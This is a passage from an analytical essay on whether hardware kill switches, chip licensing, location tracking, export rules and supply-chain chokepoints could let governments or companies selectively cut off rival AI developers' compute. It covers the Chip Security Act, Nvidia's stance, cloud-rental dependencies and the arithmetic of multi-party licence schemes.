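| Firmware licence | Cuts performance, to 1% in RAND's scheme | The chip slows down when the licence expires | Design that uses existing security hardware |
| Location lock | Stops the chip outside a permitted area | The chip stops | Proposal, though the location check works on H100s |
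| Throttling circuits | Slow the chip by a chosen amount | The chip runs at full speed | Simulation |
| Location-tracking software | None | The chip runs at full speed | In use at some data centers |

### How far off the hardware is

Ansari sorted 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to working. He rates both embedded off-switches and remote disablement as requiring research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He rates location tracking in software as "near-term", a step closer, because it needs engineering but no new science. The only enforcement methods he considers ready to use operate outside the chip, such as a cloud company's power to suspend a customer. He based his ratings on published work, so a more advanced secret project could exist. Unless one does, nobody can currently stop a rival's AI chips by withholding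 an operating licence.

Ansari puts shared cryptographic control of training runs in his lowest category, "speculative", because no prototype exists and nobody has settled basic matters such as what happens when one party fails to respond. That should worry people who hope to make the switch safe by having several parties control it. A switch controlled by one party is easier to build, so governments in a hurry might well get that version first and promise to share control later.

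New hardware also takes a long time to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and another four years would pass before the mechanisms were widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari adds that the plan depends on a few companies still dominating advanced chip production by then.

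Chips with an off-switch could provide most computing power well before the four years for spreading are over. Petrie cites Emberson and Owen's estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If this continues, every new chip has an off-switch and nobody throws an old one away, chips without a switch would provide half of all computing power after ten months, a quarter after 20 and a sixteenth after 40. Frontier developers would probably come to depend on licences sooner, because they buy so many of the newest chips. A developer that lost its licences in the fourth year could still run whatever older machines it had kept. These would be far too slow to compete at the frontier but enough to keep some kind of service going.

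This makes the hardware half of the monopoly argument's first premise mostly a claim about the 2030s. Firmware could make remote shutoff possible sooner, but it would be less secure. Even weak security might be enough against a large, law-abiding company with auditors, since such a company is unlikely to break into its own chips.

### Nvidia's refusal and the Chip Security Act

All of these schemes depend on the chip designers, and the largest, Nvidia, publicly opposes the idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it writes that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company argues that a built-in switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure in equipment such as medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It compares the idea to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip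 of 1993, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it that could have let others tamper with the system.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, because customers may not want chips that an American company or agency can turn off. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that a chip with 80 billion transistors contains no hidden switch. But Nvidia's objection is reasonable, and Sastry and colleagues share the worry about hackers.

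The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on the subject, would require verification of a chip's location, which is much less than a remote off switch. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to deal with chips bought legally abroad and then smuggled into China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to meet the requirement: inspecting the facility, having a company attest to the location, or having the chip signal its position when it comes online. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, as The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely* explains.

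A House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early December, House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include the bill in the final defence authorisation act, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the defence act, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland writes that the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so it would not affect the clusters that American frontier developers run at home.

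The industry has disagreed about whether such tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, gave a different account in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* that November. According to Newsroom America's report of the interview, he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do what the bill required, and had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The exchange was about locating chips, so it is not evidence that Nvidia could switch them off.

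Nvidia's behaviour gives Foster's account some support. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips across data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in that region had to enrol in it to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a single frontier training run can use.

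### Whether tracking leads to disabling

Opponents of chip tracking fear that it will lead to chips being disabled remotely. The simplest reply is that location software cannot stop a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says that a chip with such software would work exactly as before, even if moved to a forbidden country. The software could locate the chip to within about 50 miles but could not see what it was computing. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Chinese-language news report, likewise describes Fleet Intelligence as a lightweight program on the customer's servers, not a remote switch.

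This reply describes the software correctly. An owner could delete the program and the chip would still run. Companies could also satisfy the bill through inspections or inventories, without installing anything.

The Action Fund overstates the legal reply when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chipmaker could still add a switch voluntarily, and Congress could still require one later. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by a Washington research institute, read a draft as prohibiting features that disable chips without due process, which would be a stronger protection. Which reading applies depends on the wording that Congress adopts.

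The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, which criticizes the bill, reports that earlier versions would also have the Commerce Department assess whether further mechanisms were needed, including ones that reduce a chip's performance or act as a kill switch. The assessment would not require such mechanisms, and officials could conclude that they would do more harm than good. But the department that already runs the tracking would then be considering disablement as well.

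The best evidence for the opponents comes from Foster, a cosponsor of the tracking bill. According to Newsroom America, he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, though the tracking bill has not yet passed. The stricter bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check of the licence before a chip could connect, which is the basic idea of an operating licence. His plan may come to nothing, especially with Nvidia against it, but it shows that at least one supporter regards location tracking as a first step.

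Location tracking can also provide three things that a licensing scheme needs: a list of chips, a way for each chip to prove its identity, and a channel for messages between the chip and the authoriser. It does not provide the mechanism that refuses to compute when no licence arrives, which Ansari says would take years of research and development. Tracking would therefore make a later off-switch cheaper to run and perhaps easier to pass into law, but it would not make the chip easier to stop. Buyers abroad may not care about this distinction. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

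Tracking chips could help someone deny a rival computing power long before any chip has an off switch, because it reveals which building the chips are in. A government that knows the building can go to its owner or its electricity supplier.

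## Cutting off compute without a switch in the chip

Nobody can yet stop an AI chip by withholding an operating licence. But a developer's cluster depends on the company that rents out the chips, the power company, software suppliers, repair engineers and chipmakers, and any of them can already refuse to serve the developer. Some of these refusals could stop the developer within minutes, while others would take months or years.

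### Renting from a competitor

Cloud companies can cut off one customer's computing power quickly without interrupting the others. A customer reaches its rented chips through an account, which the cloud company can suspend in minutes and restore about as quickly. In practice, contracts slow this down, because a company that cuts off a paying customer without grounds can expect a lawsuit.

Several frontier developers rent computing power from companies that sell competing models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it filed for a stock-market listing in 2026 and had to describe its risks to investors. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic, critical suppliers of its computing power and direct rivals in AI. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that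 relying on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also warns that the cloud companies might favour their own models when they allocate computing capacity. Companies list even unlikely risks in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's rivals intend, though it is good evidence that Anthropic depends on them.

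Anthropic also rents computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which merged in early 2026 with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic" and "evil" earlier that year. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that in May Anthropic took all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center intended mainly for Grok. It holds about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than twice the roughly 100,000 chips that a frontier training run can use.

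SpaceX could take those chips back by giving 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quotes the clause in SpaceX's listing papers that lets either party end the agreements this way, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the same term. Musk later said, in Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*, that the lease runs for 180 days and that the notice period applies only after that, although SpaceX's filing mentioned no such lease. By his account, Anthropic was assured of the chips for at least nine months when it signed, rather than the three months implied by the filing. Musk promised a "reasonable off-ramp" but added that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point".

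A competitor can therefore lawfully stop part of a rival's computing without an emergency or a government order. SpaceX could also use the recovered chips for Grok, which would benefit it more than only denying them to Anthropic. Ninety days would give Anthropic time to look for replacements, but it rented from Musk because it was already short of capacity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 and was on course for eightyfold.

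OpenAI also buys computing power from companies that develop their own models. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and a month later it signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. The table's Amazon and SpaceX figures for Anthropic come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the Google figures come from ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

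| Developer | Rents from | Terms made public | Landlord's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 | Nova |
| Anthropic | Google | Up to a million TPUs in 2026, with another 3.5 gigawatts of them from 2027 | Gemini |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Grok |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Cloud deal signed in November 2025 | MAI |
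| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | MAI |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, agreed in November 2025 | Nova |

### Why the landlords keep renting

Evicting Anthropic would be expensive for SpaceX. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is available. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. To come out ahead, SpaceX would have to earn more by using the chips itself than it lost in rent. The Decoder took the Colossus 1 deal as a sign that Grok alone could not justify the facility.

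Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, so they would damage their own investment by shutting it down. They also sell Claude to their cloud customers, and Reuters calculates that they kept about 16 cents of every dollar of those sales in 2025. But Anthropic also depends on them for customers, because 47% of its sales that year went through them. Either company could cut off Anthropic's chips and its access to many of those customers at the same time.

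These incentives protect Anthropic in ordinary times. They would weaken if being the only supplier of frontier AI became worth more than the rent, which is the situation the monopoly argument is about.

Renting from several compute providers is a stronger protection. Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and ITPro reports that Amazon remains its primary cloud provider. If SpaceX withdrew, Claude's users would hit usage limits sooner, but the service would continue. It would stop completely only if all four providers acted together or a government gave them all the same order. The providers also depend on each other in places, since Google rents chips from SpaceX while renting out its own to Anthropic.

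After SpaceX bought Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. The announcement is evidence that a frontier developer will withdraw a service from a customer that a competitor has bought. But losing OpenAI's models would still leave Cursor free to offer its users another developer's, on any chips it liked, whereas a developer that loses its compute can't run any model, including its own. OpenAI also gave about eleven weeks' notice, which a company trying to knock out a rival by surprise would be unlikely to do.

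### Electricity

A power company can disconnect a data center in seconds. Batteries and diesel generators usually take over, but few sites store enough fuel to run a large cluster for long. Reconnecting the building is simple, though engineers then have to restart thousands of machines and resume any training run from the last saved copy.

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers electricity users that draw 75 megawatts or more. Those connecting to the grid after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when power is so short that it is already disconnecting other customers. Legislators wanted to stop data centers from making blackouts worse for everyone else. The requirement depends on a user's size and connection date, not on what its computers are doing. The law shows that a state can make large data centers install equipment for switching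 them off, but it gives no one an obvious way to shut down some AI developers while sparing others.

Cutting electricity is also an imprecise way to target a particular company because it affects everyone using the building. At Colossus 1, where Anthropic has all the capacity, a power cut would affect only one developer. In an ordinary cloud data center, it could also take a hospital's records and a bank's website offline.

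Data centers are also becoming less dependent on the public grid. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that data centers in the United States plan to secure for themselves, enough to supply 65% of the country's homes. Developers may not build all of it, but a grid operator will have much less power over the data centers that do get their own gas plants. Anyone who wants to shut those data centers down will have to go to the gas supplier or the regulator that issued the plant's permits.

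### Software and repairs

Microsoft's treatment of Nayara Energy shows how abruptly a supplier can withdraw software. The European Union sanctioned Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Within days Microsoft cut off Nayara's employees' email and Teams accounts because of the sanctions, though no Indian court or agency had ordered it to. Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had lost access to its own data and to products it had paid for, and Microsoft restored the service before the end of the month.

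The Nayara case is good evidence that a provider can remotely cut off a customer in another country faster than a court can respond. It also shows that a customer with lawyers and a cooperative court can reverse a cut-off in about a week. The case had nothing to do with competition in AI, and Nayara lost office software that the refinery's machinery did not depend on. An AI developer that lost the same software would have trouble coordinating its staff, but its models would keep answering users.

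Some software on the cluster itself has to check in with the supplier's server, and it can stop as soon as the supplier refuses. Other software, once installed on the developer's own machines, will normally keep running without updates, although hackers will find flaws that nobody repairs, and newer chips may not work with it. Refusing updates is therefore closer to degradation than denial. The supplier could stop the machines much faster by sending an update that broke them, but that would be sabotage, and every other customer would learn that the supplier was willing to do it.

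Withdrawing maintenance would also work slowly, for the same sort of reason. If a cluster lost 5% of its chips every year and nobody replaced them, it would still have 77% after five years. Other parts would probably fail sooner, and a frontier developer would want new chips long before then.

Chip factories depend much more on outside engineers. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable ASML's most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reportedly reassured Dutch officials that it could do this. If the report is right, a remote off-switch already exists at the stage of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers. It was planned for an invasion, though, and nobody has used it. It would also work poorly against a single AI developer, because it would stop production for all of TSMC's customers and leave their existing chips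 running.

American legislators have tried to use servicing against China. Eastland writes that an earlier version of the Match Act, which is set to go into the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would have stopped companies such as ASML from maintaining existing machines. The version agreed in December 2026 lets them do so with American permission. This softer version may be more useful to officials, because a ban can be used only once, while a recurring need for permission gives them repeated chances to refuse, even after the machine has been sold. The permission then resembles an operating licence that is enforced by withholding engineers.

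### The supply of new chips

A chipmaker can refuse to sell new chips to one customer, and a government can block sales to a whole country. Existing machines keep running, so the harm comes from competitors adding compute. Suppose two developers start with equal compute, one gets no new chips, and the other's compute grows fourfold a year, the pace that O'Gara and colleagues reported for the largest training runs. The developer without new chips has half as much compute as the other after six months and a quarter as much after a year. Its customers may notice only that the competitor's models are improving faster.

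The AI Overwatch Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would stop chipmakers from selling China anything as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. On the same assumptions, a developer with no other source of chips would end that period with an eighth of its competitor's compute. Chinese developers have other sources, so this is an upper limit on the harm. A related proposal, the Gain AI Act, would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before anyone could sell them to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the lobbying that removed the Gain AI Act from the 2025 defence package.

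Frontier developers are becoming less dependent on Nvidia. According to NDTV Profit, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimates the company's share of leading AI developers' future computing agreements at 39%, down from more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. The shift to other chips reduces dependence on a single designer but not on a single manufacturer, because TSMC makes Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes dependence on Taiwanese factories, especially TSMC's, as a significant vulnerability.

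The chokepoints compare as follows.

| Chokepoint | Who holds it | How fast it stops a running model | Whom it can single out | How it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Cloud company | Minutes, or months if the contract requires notice | One customer | The company restores the account |
| Electricity | Utility or grid operator | Seconds, or longer with backup power | One building | The utility reconnects it and engineers restart the machines |
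| Software | Supplier | At once if the program checks in online, otherwise perhaps never | One customer | The supplier restores access |
| Repairs | Equipment makers and the governments that license them | Years | One data center or factory | Engineers return |
| New chips | Chip designers, TSMC and governments | Never directly | One customer or country | Deliveries resume, but the lost time remains |

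### The American rule on rented chips

Withholding new chips usually hurts a rival slowly, but it can work quickly if the rival rents its computing power. The provider wants more chips, so whoever controls the supply can refuse to deliver them unless the provider cuts off the rival. The US government adopted a rule in November 2026 that works partly in this way.

American export controls had covered the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought for a data center in Shanghai.

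The new rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, and took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a large amount of compute to companies from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese developer can't get round the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

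A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, less than 1% of the chips in a 100,000-chip training run. The limit also applies across data centers linked to share work, so a provider can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

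The rule matters to the monopoly argument because it reaches chips already in use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips in a foreign data center can need new authorisation if the owner starts using them for a restricted customer. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An owner that fears losing its supply of chips can close a developer's account itself, without an American official entering the building or sending the chips a signal, and the developer may lose the use of a running cluster that day.

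The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but largely exempts American companies there as long as the exporter reports the shipments. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Officials have thus restricted computing power according to both who uses it and what for, without any technology in the chip to enforce the restriction.

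The rule's effect is uncertain, partly because its legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The AI Overwatch Act also contains limits on remote access by Chinese AI companies, so Congress may settle part of the question through the defence bill.

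### Nvidia's condition on its customers

Nvidia set its own condition before the bill became law. Mint, citing CNBC, reported on 17 November that the company had warned buyers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them and Nvidia to legal action. Nvidia also indicated that it would not sell chips to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

A cloud company that rents 6,000 of its 10,000 GPUs to Chinese customers would have to take back at least 1,000 to keep buying from Nvidia. The federal rule is much stricter for a company of that size. If the GPUs were H100s, the company would need a licence once such customers could use about 750 of them, or 7.5% of the total.

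Nvidia's reported concern was legal liability, and its policy left Chinese developers with up to half of each landlord's chips, so the policy is weak evidence that Nvidia wants to decide which AI developers survive. But it shows that a chipmaker can influence who uses its chips after selling them, just by choosing its customers. A dominant supplier could in principle set the same condition against a single named developer. Competition authorities would have grounds to object, and landlords could increasingly turn to other chips, but both would take time.

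Of all these measures, the federal rule comes closest to selective denial of AI compute, since it works against American developers' foreign rivals and leaves the American developers running. It would not create an AI monopoly, because American developers would still compete with each other and Chinese developers would keep the chips they have at home. There is no evidence that the rule, the treatment of Nayara, the plan for ASML's machines or the Texas law was meant to create one.

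### Tenants and owners

A developer's exposure depends heavily on whether it rents its computing power. Google designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centers, so a competitor could take back only the extra capacity Google rents from SpaceX. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 and can recover it from its tenant. Many of Anthropic's most important contracts are with rivals. Closing a cloud account therefore works only against tenants, and the few companies that can do it are among the hardest to cut off.

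A company that wanted to be the only one still operating could not, even then, shut down a competitor that owned its machines and generated its own power. It would need a government to order the shutdown.

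## What makes a shutdown selective

A selective shutdown requires both a way to stop rivals' machines and a way to keep at least one developer's machines running. A government that stopped every AI cluster in the world would not create a monopoly, because no developer would be left running. An official can meet both requirements by writing an order that lists some companies and leaves out another. If the switch is in the chips, whoever controls it needs a technical way to spare one developer.

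Safety can be a good reason to want a selective shutdown. If investigators know whose model is attacking hospitals, stopping that developer alone is much better than stopping everyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) is the first part of a three-part report on fitting AI chips with a guarantee processor, a small extra processor that sits in a tamper-proof case and controls what the chip may do. It distinguishes rules that bind every chip alike from "discretionary" mechanisms, which let an authority restrict a particular device or owner. Discretion is useful when the reason for acting is something a chip can't detect, such as a crime by its owner, but the authority can also use it against a competitor.

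### Telling one developer's chips from another's

AI chips already leave the factory with unique numbers that are hard to remove, according to an early proposal in the magazine Asterisk for a chip register. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building an unmodifiable identity number into each chip and writing the same number into its operating licence, so that owners can't use one licence on many chips. This would also let whoever issues the licences decide about each chip separately.

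Petrie's off-switch ties each licence to a random number from one circuit on the chip. The number doesn't reveal whose chip sent it, though the issuer may learn this from the account that forwards the request. In one variant, the circuit sends its identity number and a counter, so the request itself identifies the chip.

Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips would also allow selective refusals. If one developer had bought a whole batch, withholding signatures for that batch would stop only that developer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody could sabotage a batch and then buy it. Mixing would also make it impossible to single out a rival by batch, because refusing to sign for one batch would affect many customers.

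An issuer may not need to identify anyone to make a shutdown selective if only some developers' chips have the switch. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without such mechanisms will keep growing until the mechanisms are ready. If the issuer then refused everybody, a developer would carry on if it had enough unrestricted chips or had designed its own without the switch. A rule that looks neutral could have a similar effect. Aarne and Petrie point out that a group of states with enough votes could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one other state.

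The holder of the switch could also secretly exempt its own chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that bypasses the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to approve anyone else's. A less skilled holder could delay installing a stricter version of the firmware until everyone else had installed it. In both cases, the holder can treat all other chips alike because its own no longer need approval. A legal exemption in an emergency order would have the same effect, but openly.

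### Chip registers as targeting lists

To use identity numbers against a particular developer, the issuer has to know which numbers belong to that developer's chips. The register proposed in Asterisk would list each chip's owner, update the entry at each sale, and track damaged and retired chips. Ansari rates both such registers and software-based location tracking as near-term.

Aarne and Petrie want a register in order to inspect chips for tampering, trace violations to whoever controls the chips, and find stockpiles of unrestricted ones. They say the system could do without a register only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, always blocked violations, and nobody was worried about chips outside the system. They think it very unlikely that all three conditions will hold when governments first rely on the technology. A serious licensing scheme would therefore probably include a register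 of who owns which chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, and five of those also include kill switches or licences that chips must renew. Anyone with access to both parts of such a system could look up a competitor's chips and refuse to renew their licences.

Much of the list already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, to the company that owns them, and has identified facilities that house 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites it could verify from public sources, but frontier developers use large sites. A government with customs records and the power to question chipmakers could presumably do better.

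However, a register of owners doesn't show who rents the chips. Anthropic's rented chips would appear under Amazon, Google or SpaceX, and refusing licences for all of Amazon's chips would stop many businesses besides Anthropic. To single out one customer, an authority would need to know who uses each chip. The cloud company already knows this, and five of the eight proposals include reports on how owners use their compute.

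One body could keep the register and another the signing keys, so that the people who sign licences wouldn't know whose chips they were approving. But enforcement requires them to know. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" on AI development, would let the responsible parties approve or deny renewals according to current risks, legal status and compliance with safety rules. Nobody can check a developer's compliance without knowing which developer it is.

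### The arithmetic of permission

Sharing the power to issue licences is the usual remedy for its abuse. Suppose there are n licensors and a chip runs when at least k of them sign. If r of them refuse, n − r signatures remain, so the chip stops once n − r is less than k. The smallest number of refusals that stops it is

r = n − k + 1.

(Aarne and Petrie, discussing votes on new rules, give the number needed to block one as n − k, which is one too few. If three of five must sign, two refusals still leave three signatures.)

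With five licensors, stopping a chip takes five refusals if it needs one signature to run, three if it needs three, and one if it needs all five. Requiring all five signatures is strict towards the developer, but it also lets any licensor stop the chip alone. A licensor that loses its internet connection has the same effect as one that refuses.

The loose rule, under which one signature is enough, makes enforcement weaker, because a dangerous developer needs only one friendly, careless or corrupt licensor. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five licensors independently has a 10% chance of deciding wrongly, whether by refusing a law-abiding developer or by signing for a dangerous one.

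| Signatures required | Refusals that stop a chip | Chance that a law-abiding developer's chip stops | Chance that a dangerous developer's chip runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |

The majority rule does well on both counts, but mainly because the licensors act independently. Five agencies that answer to the same president are closer to one licensor than to five. Allies may also vote together, and three of the five licensors can then refuse to sign for their rivals' chips while supplying all three signatures their own chips need. Aarne and Petrie see the same danger with three large states or blocs, where any two could make demands of the third.

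If all five licensors must sign, any one of them can stop its rivals' chips by refusing, but its own chips still need the other four signatures. The threat that the others would refuse in return might deter all five from trying. That deterrent fails if the other four hesitate to retaliate, or if the licensor has a private exemption for its own chips. The unanimity rule is ideal for a would-be monopolist with such an exemption, because it can stop everyone else without allies.

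Requiring more signatures on each licence makes forgery harder but wrongful denial easier. Before the embedded off-switch, Petrie proposed a firmware scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) that would guard against a leaked key by having several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of them, sign each licence. With six regulators, a thief would need four keys to forge a licence, but three refusals would stop a law-abiding developer.

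### When "all must agree" means the opposite

Requiring more signatures has the opposite effect if the chip runs by default and stops only on an explicit "off" command. Requiring all five licensors to sign that command protects the developer, because any one of them can prevent the shutdown by refusing. A chip that needs permission to run gives the same protection only if one signature is enough. In general, with n licensors, an "off" command that needs m signatures corresponds to a permission that needs n − m + 1.

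People who call for shared control can easily confuse requiring agreement to disable a chip with requiring agreement to keep it running. Ansari mentions proposals that would require several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone could disable a chip, though nobody has designed such a system in detail. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that all or a majority of a set of governments might have to sign each licence, "to ensure international accountability". Requiring every government to sign would let any one of them shut the chips down by refusing, even though both proposals sound like safeguards against one country acting alone.

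An "off" command is also unreliable because, as Petrie objected, it may never reach the chip. Designers who want a shutdown to require every licensor's agreement must therefore let any one licensor keep the chip running, even though that rule sounds weak.

### Rivals in the east, the holder in the west

Aarne and Petrie offer three ways to limit abuse: locking chips to a region without distinguishing between devices, guaranteeing a baseline of computation, and accepting a licence from any one major state. It would be hard for all three to handle a case where the rivals' clusters are all in an eastern region and the switch-holder's own cluster is in a western one. Anyone who can treat the two regions differently could then stop every rival without knowing who owns the chips.

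The case is simplified, but geography does separate some developers. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud regions in 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. China and the United States together hosted 49 of the regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world hosted 52. A switch that distinguished between those two countries would separate many Chinese developers from their American rivals, but it would be much less useful to one American developer against another.

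Aarne and Petrie say a region lock gives the owner of the landmark servers, which check chips' locations, some choice over where chips can run but no way to discriminate among devices. That holds only if the chips' messages are anonymous, and the first part of the report acknowledges that an authority might refuse to answer anonymous messages.

In the hard case, anonymity doesn't protect the rivals. If the operator turns off the servers in the east, where the rivals are, every chip there stops while the western cluster keeps running. Eastern hospitals and banks would lose their AI chips too, which would bring protests but wouldn't restart the rivals' chips. A lock could also single out one developer within a region. Location checks are usually accurate only to the level of a country, but a server close to the chip could make them precise enough to identify a building with a single tenant,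 such as Colossus 1.

Chips could instead trust landmark servers run by several states, as the first part of the report suggests. This would keep the eastern clusters running if another state had a server close enough to confirm their location. That server would have to be in or near the eastern region, where the local authorities might be able to disconnect it.

A guaranteed baseline would let chips do some work even without a licence. Small clusters with slow connections to the outside could run anything, up to roughly the amount of compute criminals could get hold of anyway. Larger clusters could run workloads an authority had permanently approved, such as answering users' questions with a model it had found to be safe. The first part of the report compares this guarantee to a bill of rights.

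If the eastern rivals were allowed only small clusters, they would be out of the frontier market, and the western developer would have its service monopoly. If their current models had permanent approval, they could keep serving customers, but the switch-holder could still stop them from training new models while it trained its own. It might then build a development lead without being the only supplier.

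Much would depend on whether approval came before the crisis. An authority has good reason to approve models slowly, since it could never withdraw approval and a model's dangers may emerge long after release. The newest models, which matter most to competition, would therefore be the most likely to lack protection. And if an approved model were the one attacking hospitals, nobody could stop it by withholding a licence. The baseline is also technically difficult. Owners would have little reason to install a stricter version, so loopholes might stay open permanently. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline would have to wait for later versions of the technology. They also doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, even with a baseline.

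The eastern developers are best protected if a licence from any one major state is enough to keep their clusters running. If the switch-holder is one of five licensing states and refuses to sign, any of the other four can license the clusters from any distance, because a licence is only data. A shutdown would require all five to refuse. They might do so honestly if they believed that the danger came from the east, but the switch-holder would have to persuade four other governments.

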